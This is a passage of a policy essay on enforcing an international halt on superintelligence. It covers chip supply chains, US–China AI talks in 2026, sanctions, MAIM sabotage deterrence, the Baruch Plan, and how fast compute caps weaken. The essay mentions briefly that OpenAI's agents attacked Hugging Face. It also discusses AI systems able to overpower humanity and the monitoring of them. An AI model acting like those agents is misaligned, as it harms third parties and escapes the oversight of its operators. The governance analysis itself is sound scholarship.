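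The case is better evidence about the methods governments could use immediately against a secret AI project than about inspections, which the convention did not provide for. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective ways to find such a project. In the Soviet Union, those methods took about fifteen years to expose a programme that had tens of thousands of employees and a fatal accident. A secret AI project might employ far fewer people and need much less time. Modern satellites and offers of asylum would improve the odds of detection, but Western countries already welcomed Soviet defectors, and few of the scientists had any chance to leave.

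Later attempts to add inspections failed. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement on verification, arguing that it would put companies' secrets at risk without catching determined cheats. AI companies and intelligence agencies would probably raise the same objection to foreign inspectors in their data centres, which is one reason Baker and colleagues propose guarded computers.

Some scientists from the Soviet biological weapons programme said they had believed that the United States was secretly making such weapons too, and that their work protected their country. Verification might have reassured them and weakened their government's case for the programme. A scientist who expected a secret superintelligence to kill her family would have a stronger reason to expose it than they had, but a government planning such a project would try to recruit people who did not expect that.

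## Rival states and countries that refuse to join

The Soviet Union broke a treaty it had signed and helped to write. A government could also refuse to sign one, and inspectors would then have no right to enter its data centres. The effect of a refusal depends on what the country could build alone. For most countries that is very little, because no country makes the most advanced AI chips by itself.

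### Which governments matter most

| Country | What it controls |
|---|---|
| United States | Most of the leading AI developers and large data centres; Nvidia and most other chip designers; chip-design software; many chip-making tools |
| China | Most of the other leading developers; its own chip designers and factories; most of the world's refining of rare earths |
| Taiwan | TSMC, which makes most advanced chips |
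| Netherlands | ASML, the only maker of the finest printing machines |
| South Korea | SK Hynix and Samsung, which make most of the fast memory that AI chips need |
| Japan | Chip-making tools and specialised chemicals |
| Germany | Mirrors and lasers for ASML's machines |

The United States has the most influence over the other suppliers. It claims legal authority over what foreign chip factories sell if they use American software or equipment, as nearly all advanced factories outside China do. Under American pressure, the Netherlands and Japan restricted exports of chip-making machines in 2023.

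Finished chips are even more concentrated. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, 2025) found that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in its database and China had 15 per cent. The database covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's total, so these shares are rough.

An agreement between the United States and China would stop nearly all frontier development at first, but it would not be enough for long. The Gulf states, India and several European countries also have data centres, and engineers from closed laboratories could move there. The two governments would need suppliers to stop deliveries to these countries, and someone would have to deal with the chips already there. China would have enough engineers, electricity and factories to carry on alone, though more slowly, if it refused to join. If the United States refused, no other group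 of countries could make up for its absence.

President Trump said on 20 November 2026 that he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He wants the investment at home, but the policy would also put more of the world's chips where a single government could switch them off. This may unintentionally make American consent even more important.

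### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met three times between May and November 2026. After the first meeting, in Beijing, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI, as the South China Morning Post (2026) reported.

China and the United States settled a few details in Washington in September. *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, lists a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House announced both in almost the same words, but called AI "super intelligence" (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026)).

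Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other. Also, a government can only report what it knows. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to find out that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, so a warning to Beijing would have come after the attack was over.

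Trump had little interest in going further. On the day the talks began, he posted that superintelligence would be a big topic but that "I want to leave it exactly where it is" (The News International's *Trump says Superintelligence will be a ‘big topic’ with Xi* (2026)). In a speech on 10 November, his Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). He added that they "should harbor no illusions" about their differences.

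Six days later the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips. Chinese companies that could not buy such chips had been able to rent time on them in data centres abroad. China's foreign ministry called the rule a typical case of economic coercion, and its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures the day before Trump arrived for the next meeting, according to a CNN story on the Japanese site HeadTopics, *トランプ氏と習氏、AI分野での協力誇示 それでも突きつけられる厳しい現実*.

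That meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, and lasted about an hour. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), from the news aggregator BigGo Finance, reported that the two presidents had agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. China's official account does not confirm this. Xi asked for coordination to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, and Trump called for cooperation on super intelligence, but the Chinese foreign ministry described no safety mechanism, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes. Xinhua's version, which Global Times (2026) relayed, does not mention guardrails either. The same day, Trump told the APEC leaders that the United States opposed any global regulation that could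 control or stifle AI.

The next day, however, Trump himself announced "joint guardrails". He told reporters that he liked the name super intelligence, but "Problem is, it may be too super." He described the guardrails as something he and Xi were going to do, but did not explain what they would be, when negotiations would begin or how they would apply to each country. The "minimum guardrails" in the earlier report are therefore best understood as an American statement of intent.

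Bessent also said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and that AI should not start major military operations by itself (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). China's foreign ministry did not mention limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The report also says that Xi and President Biden made a similar promise about nuclear weapons in 2024. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the new understanding (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

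By the end of November, the two governments had agreed to talk and to tell each other about incidents. They had not agreed to slow or halt AI development, cap training compute, or admit inspectors. The incident channel is a little like the early stages of MIRI's plan, and officials would already know whom to contact if both leaders suddenly became frightened.

Trump's change of tone is harder to interpret. In two months he went from wanting to leave AI as it was to saying he worried it might be too powerful, and no campaign for a halt had persuaded him. KJZZ links the announcement to a series of technical outages in the United States, after which he replaced the White House's cyber director. The remark supports the hope that political will can appear quickly, but he made it while promising to keep building data centres and to sell China only "older chips".

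Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the summit of the G20, a group of large economies, near Miami on 14 and 15 December (TASR's *Trump nevie, či bude Putin na nadchádzajúcom summite G20 v Miami* (2026)). According to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026), they still have to settle tariff cuts there, and their trade truce runs out on 10 January. A consultant Ng interviewed in Shenzhen thought both sides would probably begin with easier subjects such as farm exports, partly to build trust.

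### What China wants

Xi sounds closer to supporting a halt than Trump does. But China's *Global AI Governance Initiative* already said in October 2023 that AI must always remain under human control, so Xi's words in Shenzhen are weak evidence that anything has alarmed him since. The same document opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' development of AI, and the use of technological monopolies and coercion to disrupt supply chains. China has since continued to ask for safety rules written jointly by all countries and unrestricted access to the technology.

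Chinese officials usually present safety as a condition for progress. At Davos in January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang compared safety to a car's brakes, saying that a driver cannot accelerate confidently without them. That August the government set a target for new AI devices and agents to reach more than 70 per cent use by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. The target shows that the government regards AI mainly as something the country needs more of, but it does not rule out a ban on superintelligence, because China could pursue much of it with existing models, which MIRI's draft treaty would permit.

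Chinese commentators have rejected calls to slow AI development because they distrust the people making them. In September, Global Times dismissed Amodei's plan for pacing AI as an attempt to hold China back. Two months earlier, according to Asia Times (2026), state media and commentators argued that Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai. They also predicted that more American restrictions would only make Chinese companies more self-sufficient.

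This suspicion has some basis. Amodei's willingness to slow down had depended on Chinese developers being unable to catch up, and Bessent said after Shenzhen that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. A Chinese official who reads these statements alongside the new chip rule could reasonably conclude that the Americans want China to slow down first, even if the official fully accepts that superintelligence is dangerous.

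Scholars close to the government are more hopeful about talks. A commentary from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai described the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI as promising and suggested that the May summit had helped make discussion of the subject more pragmatic. After Shenzhen, Wu Xinbo, head of Fudan's Institute of International Studies, told Global Times that officials should now put the presidents' understandings into practice. In the same article, He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank, said that the United States had to take concrete steps to undo the damage from its restrictions.

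A few prominent Chinese scientists go much further. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the technology company Baidu, signed the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be built safely and strong public support for building it. Xi had praised Yao in a public letter the year before. A campaign in China could therefore build on some existing support, though nobody outside the leadership knows how much influence such scientists have on this question.

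### Cutting off chips and trade

If a country refuses to join a halt, the simplest response is to stop selling it chips. Most countries could not replace them, since even a rich one would need many years to reproduce the work of TSMC and ASML.

Denying chips to a country works much less well if it already has them. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, about 220 of them failed or had memory faults within 54 days, a rate of about 9 per cent a year. A country that refused to join, owned 10,000 H100s, lost them at that rate and could replace none would still have about 6,200 after five years. It could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in roughly the first four months. Suppliers would have to refuse a country before it had a large stock, and so before anyone knew whether it would join.

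Denial works more slowly against China and has more serious drawbacks. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Trump described one drawback at his press conference, saying that if Americans would not sell chips to the Chinese, "they'll make them themselves." Bessent believes that Chinese chip-makers are probably many years behind. But he reported that Chinese companies were ordering few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced chips they can buy with a licence, because China was building its own supply.

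Both men may be right. The restrictions slow China down now, but they also give it a reason to build factories that would make later restrictions useless. They would be most valuable if a halt were only a few years away, but China cannot currently get them lifted by joining a halt. If the United States offered to sell China chips for permitted uses in return for inspections, the restrictions could encourage China to cooperate.

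China can also retaliate. It dominates the supply of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and many electronic parts. Despite a trade deal in 2025, Chinese rare earth exports to the United States were still about 75 per cent below their level before China imposed its own export controls, according to an American think tank cited by HeadTopics.

Wider economic sanctions have a mixed record. Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott counted about a third of the cases in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* as at least partly successful. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), the political scientist Robert Pape reviewed 40 of those cases and agreed that only five were successes. North Korea carried out five more nuclear tests after the United Nations imposed sanctions over its first test in 2006. Sanctions also take years to have much effect, whereas a large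 training run takes months.

### Bombing a data centre

Yudkowsky's 2023 article in *TIME* became notorious for proposing to bomb data centres in countries that ignored the AI moratorium he called for. He wanted governments to fear a war less than a breach of the moratorium. He thought preventing extinction by AI should take priority over preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of such an exchange.

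Critics objected that this would mean attacking countries that had never signed any agreement. Supporters replied that most governments would probably give in to diplomacy or sanctions first, and that Yudkowsky was only being frank about what treating AI like nuclear proliferation would mean. Neither reply helps much if the country refusing to join has nuclear weapons.

How dangerous the attackers believe the data centre to be makes a great difference. Suppose that the centre would cause human extinction with probability p, and that a strike would prevent this half the time. Suppose also that the strike would start a nuclear war with probability w, and that the war would be a third as bad as extinction. The strike is then worth the risk only if

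p/2 > w/3.

If the chance of nuclear war is 20 per cent, p has to be above 13 per cent. If the chance is 0.1 per cent, which might fit a small country without nuclear weapons or powerful allies, a p of less than 0.1 per cent would be enough. These figures are invented and leave out the people the strike would kill, but they show why governments could be persuaded enough to threaten a small country but not nearly enough to threaten Russia or China.

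Israel destroyed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007, and neither raid led to a war. Syria is not known to have rebuilt its reactor. But the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that Iraq, which had no firm plan for a bomb before the raid, responded by starting a secret weapons programme. A country that lost a data centre might likewise build the next one underground.

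Larger attacks on countries without nuclear weapons have had far worse consequences. The American and Israeli war in Iran was nearly seven months old in late September 2026, and Trump was still hoping to reopen the Strait of Hormuz, a vital route for oil (CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*). Governments can also be wrong about what they are attacking. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 largely because of weapons programmes that no longer existed, and an AI project would be easier to misjudge than a chemical weapons factory.

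### Deterrence through sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rival states might restrain each other even if neither side expected AI to kill everyone. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI.

A state has little reason to start building a superintelligence if it expects its rivals to sabotage the project. Rivals would try to stop it because they would see two threats to their survival: the state may be able to dominate every other state if it keeps control of the system, and everyone may suffer if it loses control. They could begin by spying on the project, then secretly corrupt its training runs or damage its chips. If that failed, they could openly attack its computers and power supply, and finally bomb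 its data centres.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers will not attack each other because both would be destroyed. They think the major powers are already in it, because large AI projects are hard to hide and easy to damage. They want governments to make it more stable by stating in advance what would provoke an attack, building data centres far from cities, and allowing some inspection.

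A leader could accept this argument while dismissing the risk of extinction. A leader who expected whoever built superintelligence first to keep control of it would have an especially strong reason to sabotage a rival's attempt. MAIM would therefore achieve some of what campaigners hope to achieve through persuasion. But it would not halt AI development, since Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want countries to keep competing in AI as long as none makes a bid for dominance. They doubt that a voluntary moratorium would work, because armies want many of the dangerous capabilities and nobody has a good way to check compliance.

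The scheme depends on noticing a dangerous project in time. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues that governments watching for chips and data centres could miss an advance in algorithms or a project spread over many sites. They could also mistake ordinary research for a bid for dominance. Suppose a rival has a 2 per cent chance of making such a bid in a given year, and spies would notice a real bid 80 per cent of the time but raise a false alarm in 5 per cent of years without one. Only about a quarter of alarms would then be genuine, and sabotage in response to the rest would be an unprovoked attack on a great power.

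Such mistakes matter more than they would under nuclear deterrence. A government retaliates for a nuclear attack after unmistakable explosions, but under MAIM it has to attack first, based on its judgement of what a rival is going to build. *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), by Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that these differences undermine the comparison. A state might also doubt that sabotage would delay its rival long enough to justify a war. Each side would have a reason to hide and fortify its data centres, which would make any later treaty harder to verify.

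Governments would also need to agree on what counts as going too far. *Superintelligence Strategy* warns most strongly about the point at which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves. David Abecassis, who works on governance at MIRI, argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that a line drawn there would come too late and be too hard to recognise. Amodei says AI already does an increasing share of this work, so there may be no clear day on which a rival should attack. In reply to critics of the proposal, Hendrycks and a colleague argued that deterrence does not need perfect detection, because a substantial risk of sabotage may be enough to discourage a government. That is true of a cautious government, but one that thought it was about to lose everything might take the risk.

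### The Baruch Plan of 1946

In January 1946 the UN General Assembly unanimously passed its first resolution, which created a commission to plan the elimination of atomic weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union therefore began by formally agreeing that the weapons were too dangerous for nations to keep. The United States was the only country that had any, probably about nine that summer, and it offered to give them up.

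That spring, an American committee that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer proposed that an international authority own or manage the world's uranium mines and run all dangerous plants. The committee thought inspectors alone would never catch everyone, because a country could pass off much of the work on a bomb as civilian. Under its plan, anyone else who opened a uranium mine would obviously be breaking the rules. The authority would spread its plants among many countries, so that none would gain a great advantage by seizing those on its own territory and the others would have time to respond.

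Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a revised version to the UN on 14 June. He had added swift punishment for violators, and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape it. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that all countries first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and negotiate controls later. His plan also kept the veto.

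Each side's proposal would have made the other take the first large risk. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and given up its own research while the Americans still had bombs. Gromyko's plan would have required the Americans to destroy their bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building some. Moscow also could not easily give up the veto, since most members of the Security Council were friendly to the United States. The commission approved the American plan at the end of the year by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan never took effect. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

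Many historians doubt that either side was ready to agree. Stalin had ordered an urgent programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and the United States tested two more in the Pacific within six weeks of Baruch's speech. Advocates of persuasion can fairly say that neither government believed a bomb would kill its owner, so neither was convinced in MIRI's sense. The failure still shows that governments can agree on a danger without agreeing on who gives up what first.

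The order of concessions should be easier to agree on for AI, because nobody yet has a superintelligence to hand over. The United States and China could switch off their largest clusters on the same day. But the United States would still have more chips and better models, and China might demand that the United States give up some of that advantage first.

MIRI's draft treaty gives the United States and China vetoes. This removes the objection Gromyko raised, but it also means the joint council could not act against either country. A treaty without vetoes might make cheating riskier, but the two countries whose participation matters most would be much less likely to sign it.

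### How many convinced governments would be enough

Yudkowsky and Soares named six countries, including Russia, Germany and the United Kingdom, whose leaders could probably deter the rest. Their list fits a plan that relies on military power, but Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea would matter more than Russia or the United Kingdom for cutting off the supply of chips.

The United States and China would both have to be convinced, because nobody could force either of them without intolerable risk. The other five countries in the table would need to cooperate, but their leaders might not need to share the fear of extinction. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan depend heavily on American military protection, and the Netherlands and Germany are NATO allies of the United States. By this estimate, two deeply convinced governments and five reluctant partners could stop the supply of advanced chips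 to everyone else. The estimate applies to today's technology and assumes that the two great powers would stay united when enforcement became expensive.

In the 1960s the world's two most powerful countries, the United States and the Soviet Union, both disliked the prospect of a Chinese bomb, but not enough to fight a war together to prevent it. China refused to sign the 1963 test ban and denounced it as an attempt by the existing nuclear powers to keep their monopoly. That summer Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow find out whether the Soviet Union would help to stop the Chinese nuclear programme, possibly by force, but Khrushchev was not interested. Lyndon Johnson's advisers considered an American attack the following year and decided against it. China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

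Even peaceful enforcement would cost the convinced countries a lot. TSMC, ASML and the South Korean memory companies would lose some of their most profitable business, and their governments would probably ask for compensation. Countries without advanced AI would want something in return for giving up the chance to develop it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty promised help with civilian nuclear power to states that renounced nuclear weapons, and an AI treaty could similarly offer access to approved medical and scientific models.

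Holdouts would also need to believe that they would be safe after giving in. Libya abandoned its nuclear programme in 2003 in return for better relations with the West, and eight years later NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow Muammar Gaddafi. North Korea's government has cited his fate as a reason to keep its weapons. A country that gave up a promising AI project would want a guarantee of its safety, which Gaddafi did not get, and the United States and China would have to honour it even if either country's government changed.

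## Whether a halt would end the danger or postpone it

Even if the United States and China agreed to a halt and made every other country keep to it, developers would still know how to train large models, and the halt would protect people only while it lasted. Some researchers therefore don't expect persuasion to end the acute risk period by itself, but they think it could give people the years they need for work that would end it.

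### The case for buying time

Otto Barten, founder of a Dutch nonprofit called the Existential Risk Observatory, argued in *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety* (2023) that solving alignment would not end the danger either. He agreed with Yudkowsky that one safe AI does not stop other groups from building dangerous ones, but he saw no sign that the leading laboratories were planning a pivotal act. They talked instead about regulation that would keep powerful AI out of the wrong hands. Barten reasoned that if governments can enforce such a rule on almost everyone, they can also enforce it on the leading laboratories, which would produce a halt. He concluded that the world needs much the same regulation whether or not somebody aligns an AI.

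Extending a halt from almost everyone to everyone is harder politically than technically. A government may like a rule precisely because its own laboratories are exempt.

Barten concludes that people who want to prevent extinction should put regulation ahead of alignment research. In *AI for AI safety* (2025), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, wants the two to support each other. He expects AI systems to do more and more of the research that makes AI more capable, so that each advance speeds up the next. He thinks alignment research will fall behind unless AI systems speed it up too, and that restraint in building more capable AI gives it a chance to keep up.

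Carlsmith thinks there may be a "sweet spot" when AI systems can radically improve safety research but cannot yet overpower humanity. If the world will tolerate only limited restraint, he would save it for that period, because researchers who stopped earlier would have weaker AI to help them, and those who stopped later would be working with systems that could already take over. He acknowledges that the sweet spot may not exist or may not last long. He also acknowledges that early restraint could make later restraint easier by giving governments practice, and that people who race ahead while promising to stop at the last moment deserve suspicion.

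AI could also help prolong a halt. Carlsmith suggests it could design better monitors for chips, find terms that rival governments would both accept, and inspect a data centre without revealing its secrets. An AI inspector that reported only its verdict and deleted everything it saw would remove one of the main objections to foreign inspectors. But both governments would have to trust it, and each would want to know who had trained it.

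MIRI's leaders doubt that this plan can start safely. They think an AI able to do useful alignment research would be too dangerous to rely on until people had made great progress on alignment without it. Carlsmith considers this a serious worry, but he thinks it would be extremely foolish to give up on AI's help before anyone has tried hard to use it.

### What could end the danger

During a halt, developers might find a reliable way to build safe AI. How long the halt must last depends on who does the research. Amodei thought that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, hopes for at least a few years of work done largely by AI. Yudkowsky and Soares want researchers more intelligent than any now alive, which Carlsmith expects would require a halt of more than a decade. Scientists would have to learn how to enhance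 human intelligence and produce the enhanced people, who would then have to solve alignment at the speed of a biological brain. Running copies of human brains as software could eventually be faster, but Carlsmith cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on the technology.

Carlsmith would have regulators check each new level of capability and allow the next step once developers could show it was safe, rather than impose one long pause followed by unrestricted development. Within one country, this resembles how regulators approve aircraft. Between rivals it is much harder, because American developers would have to reveal their methods to an international body whose staff might pass them to China. Secret projects could then use these methods, which would shorten the halt. Governments could prevent such leaks by approving nothing, but then they would have no way to end the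 halt.

Barten prefers a permanent system of prevention, in which governments limit everyone's access to advanced AI for as long as necessary. He would let companies build AI that they could show was safe, but the limits on everyone else would stay. Under this system, the regulation itself ends the acute risk period, provided it never fails. Carlsmith doubts that humanity can choose to give up superintelligence forever, because enforcement will be too imperfect.

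The danger could also end if defences became strong enough to contain any dangerous AI. A commenter under Barten's post argued that an AI aligned well enough to run research, industry and security forces would soon command far more resources than any newcomer. It could find software flaws before attackers did, and block biological weapons with detectors, physical barriers and sterilisation. A ban would then be unnecessary, but developers would have to align the defending AI first, so a halt would have to last until they did. Barten replied that most people would be terrified by an AI building an industrial empire, even if its makers called it aligned, and would want to rein it in. If he is right, this route would need its own campaign to persuade people to accept more AI.

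Waiting would delay the benefits of safe superintelligence, which might cure diseases and prevent other catastrophes. Carlsmith reports that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, counting only the interests of people alive today, favours a delay of a few years at most, even if the initial risk from AI is 99 per cent. Bostrom's answer depends on how fast the risk falls. Carlsmith gives future generations more weight. About 0.75 per cent of people die each year, he notes, and he puts the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from other causes at 0.1 per cent. Even if safe superintelligence would remove both dangers, another year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks alignment research could easily achieve that for several years, though perhaps not for decades.

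### How quickly a compute cap weakens

Better algorithms gradually weaken a compute cap, even if everyone obeys it. Suppose that training a dangerous model takes D FLOP today and the law sets the cap R times lower, at D/R. If the compute needed falls by a factor of g each year, a dangerous model will take D/gᵗ FLOP after t years. The cap fails when gᵗ = R, which gives

t = ln R / ln g

Nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a dangerous model. If it took 10²⁶ FLOP, MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would have a margin of R = 100. The table shows how long different margins would last.

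| Yearly fall in compute needed (g) | R = 10 | R = 100 | R = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 16 times | 0.8 years | 1.7 years | 2.5 years |
| 60 times | 0.6 years | 1.1 years | 1.7 years |

A tenfold stricter cap buys about two more years at the slowest of these rates and only about seven months at the fastest.

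The rate of 3 comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues. They studied models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That uncertainty alone means a hundredfold margin could last from 2.8 to 7.8 years.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated a factor of 6 a year in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They put the results of 38 benchmarks on a single scale, then compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way, to measure how much extra compute alone improved performance. They attributed the rest of the improvement over time to better algorithms. The three model families they used gave factors of about 4, 5 and 20 a year, and the full range of uncertainty ran from 1 to 50. At a factor of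 1 the cap would never weaken, and at 50 a hundredfold margin would last 14 months.

The highest figure is from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which looked at the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached each level of capability with the least compute. One way of averaging the results gave 60× and another gave 16×. MIRI forecast about 20× for the following year, with an 80 per cent chance of a figure between 2× and 200×.

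MIRI's figures describe how quickly it becomes cheaper to match a level of capability that someone has already reached. Latecomers have an advantage because, as *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) mentions, they can train a small model on a larger one's answers. If a halt began before anyone built a dangerous model, there would be none to copy, and the figure of 60 would probably be too pessimistic.

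All these estimates rest on doubtful assumptions. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some of them could change a result by nearly a factor of ten. It also says that much of the progress may come from better training data rather than new algorithms. If so, some progress could continue under a ban on algorithm research, because people could still collect and clean data.

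Governments could keep lowering the cap, as Carlsmith recommends. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, they would have to lower MIRI's cap to about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP after five years to keep the same margin. By MIRI's assumptions about speed, a single H100 chip could complete such a run in about seven weeks, so inspectors would have to look for individual chips rather than data centres.

The same arithmetic applies to a secret project that starts with few chips. Using the eight-month estimate, Carlsmith calculates that a project with a tenth of the leader's compute would take a little over two years to catch up with a leader that had stopped, and one with a hundredth would take about four and a half years. Cheaper hardware would help such a project further. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate that a dollar buys about 1.3 times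 as much computation each year. Together with a threefold annual improvement in algorithms, this would cut the cost of training nearly fourfold each year, unless the halt also stopped the development of better chips.

### Why a ban on research would help

These rates come from years when researchers could publish freely and had more chips every year, so they may not hold during a halt. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), most of the gains depend on scale. Frontier developers became tens of thousands of times more efficient, while those building small models gained far less. Limits on compute would therefore make it harder to discover better methods and to benefit from them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) applies the same reasoning to research done by AI. Even if algorithms suddenly became much better, AI could not become arbitrarily more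 capable until developers had enough compute to use them.

Peter Barnett is less hopeful about limiting compute alone. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), he finds that even a cap at the compute used to train OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 would have allowed half of the innovations he studied. The two findings are compatible, because a method developed on a few chips may help mainly in a very large training run. A secret group could then accumulate discoveries for years and use them all when the halt broke down.

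This is why MIRI's treaty restricts research as well as training. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) says that governments would probably need some such restrictions to hold AI back for more than a few months. If research effort fell to 10 per cent of its previous level, the cautious end of Scher's guess, and progress slowed in proportion, a cap that would have lasted 4.2 years would last 42. Progress would probably slow by less than that, because researchers now duplicate one another's work and the remaining ones would try the most promising ideas first. If a tenfold cut in effort slowed progress only about threefold (the square root of ten), the cap would last 13 years. Automated researchers working in secret could shorten the delay further.

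Carlsmith guesses that a large coalition could be reasonably confident, for at least a few years and possibly much longer, that nobody was building an AI able to end the world. He thinks these would be the most valuable years for alignment research anyway. But a halt of several decades may fail because research on algorithms is the hardest part to verify. If no government can verify that the others have stopped this research, the assurance problem would return, and each may continue in secret even though all of them are convinced of the danger.

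### The risk of starting too late

A halt also becomes harder to enforce once someone has trained a dangerous model, which for Barnett includes any model that could substantially help to develop a directly dangerous one. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. The parameters of the largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Developers make many copies of a model's parameters during ordinary training and could not prove to a rival country that they had deleted them all. Inspectors would have to watch every small cluster able to run the model, and if its parameters became public, enforcement could become practically impossible.

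This creates a difficulty for Carlsmith's sweet spot. He would wait until AI systems could do much of the work on alignment, but he acknowledges that such systems could probably also drive rapid progress in capability if someone used them for it. The best moment to use AI for safety may therefore come after the best moment to begin a halt. Barnett wants governments to act early because nobody can identify the point of no return in advance. He wants them to track chips, fund monitoring technology and keep chip production concentrated in a few places. He is not asking them to stop AI development yet, but these steps would let them choose a halt if they are persuaded later.

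### Whether governments would keep a halt going

Technical limits matter only if governments maintain the halt long enough to reach them. The United States holds five presidential elections in twenty years. If each had a 20 per cent chance of producing a president who abandoned the halt, the halt would have about a one in three chance of lasting twenty years. The nuclear agreement with Iran failed this way. President Obama's government concluded it in 2015, and President Trump withdrew in 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was complying.

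Alarm about a problem also tends to fade. In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the political scientist Anthony Downs described a cycle in which a dramatic event makes people notice a problem and demand action, but they lose interest once they learn how much the solution would cost. A halt on AI would be especially vulnerable to this loss of interest because, if it worked, there would be no catastrophe, and after ten years a voter could reasonably wonder whether there had ever been a danger.

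However, laws often survive without much public interest. *Persistence in Policy* (2023), by the economist Zach Freitas-Groff, compares American state policies that narrowly won a referendum with those that narrowly lost. Winning raised the chance that a policy would be in force decades later, and even a century later, by more than 40 percentage points. He attributes this largely to fading attention, since few people try to reopen the question. But AI companies and their investors would have a strong reason to try to reopen the question of a halt.

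Costly restrictions have had very different lifespans:

- The United States banned alcohol by constitutional amendment in 1920 and repealed the ban in 1933, during the Depression, when the government badly needed the tax revenue.

- Germany suspended its oldest nuclear reactors for three months after the Fukushima accident in 2011, then decided to close all of them. It shut the last three in April 2023, during an energy crisis, when a poll for the broadcaster ARD found that 59 per cent of Germans thought this was wrong.

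- The International Whaling Commission voted in 1982 to suspend commercial whaling and planned to review the decision by 1990. The moratorium is still in force, but Norway resumed commercial whaling in 1993 and Japan left the commission in 2019.

These cases show that a restriction can last longer than the alarm that produced it. Germany's case is the most encouraging for a halt, because the policy survived after most voters had turned against it. But utilities cannot quickly restart a reactor they have begun to dismantle, whereas a company could switch stored AI chips back on within days. The whaling moratorium helped several species recover even though some countries kept hunting, but a halt on superintelligence would not work with such exceptions.

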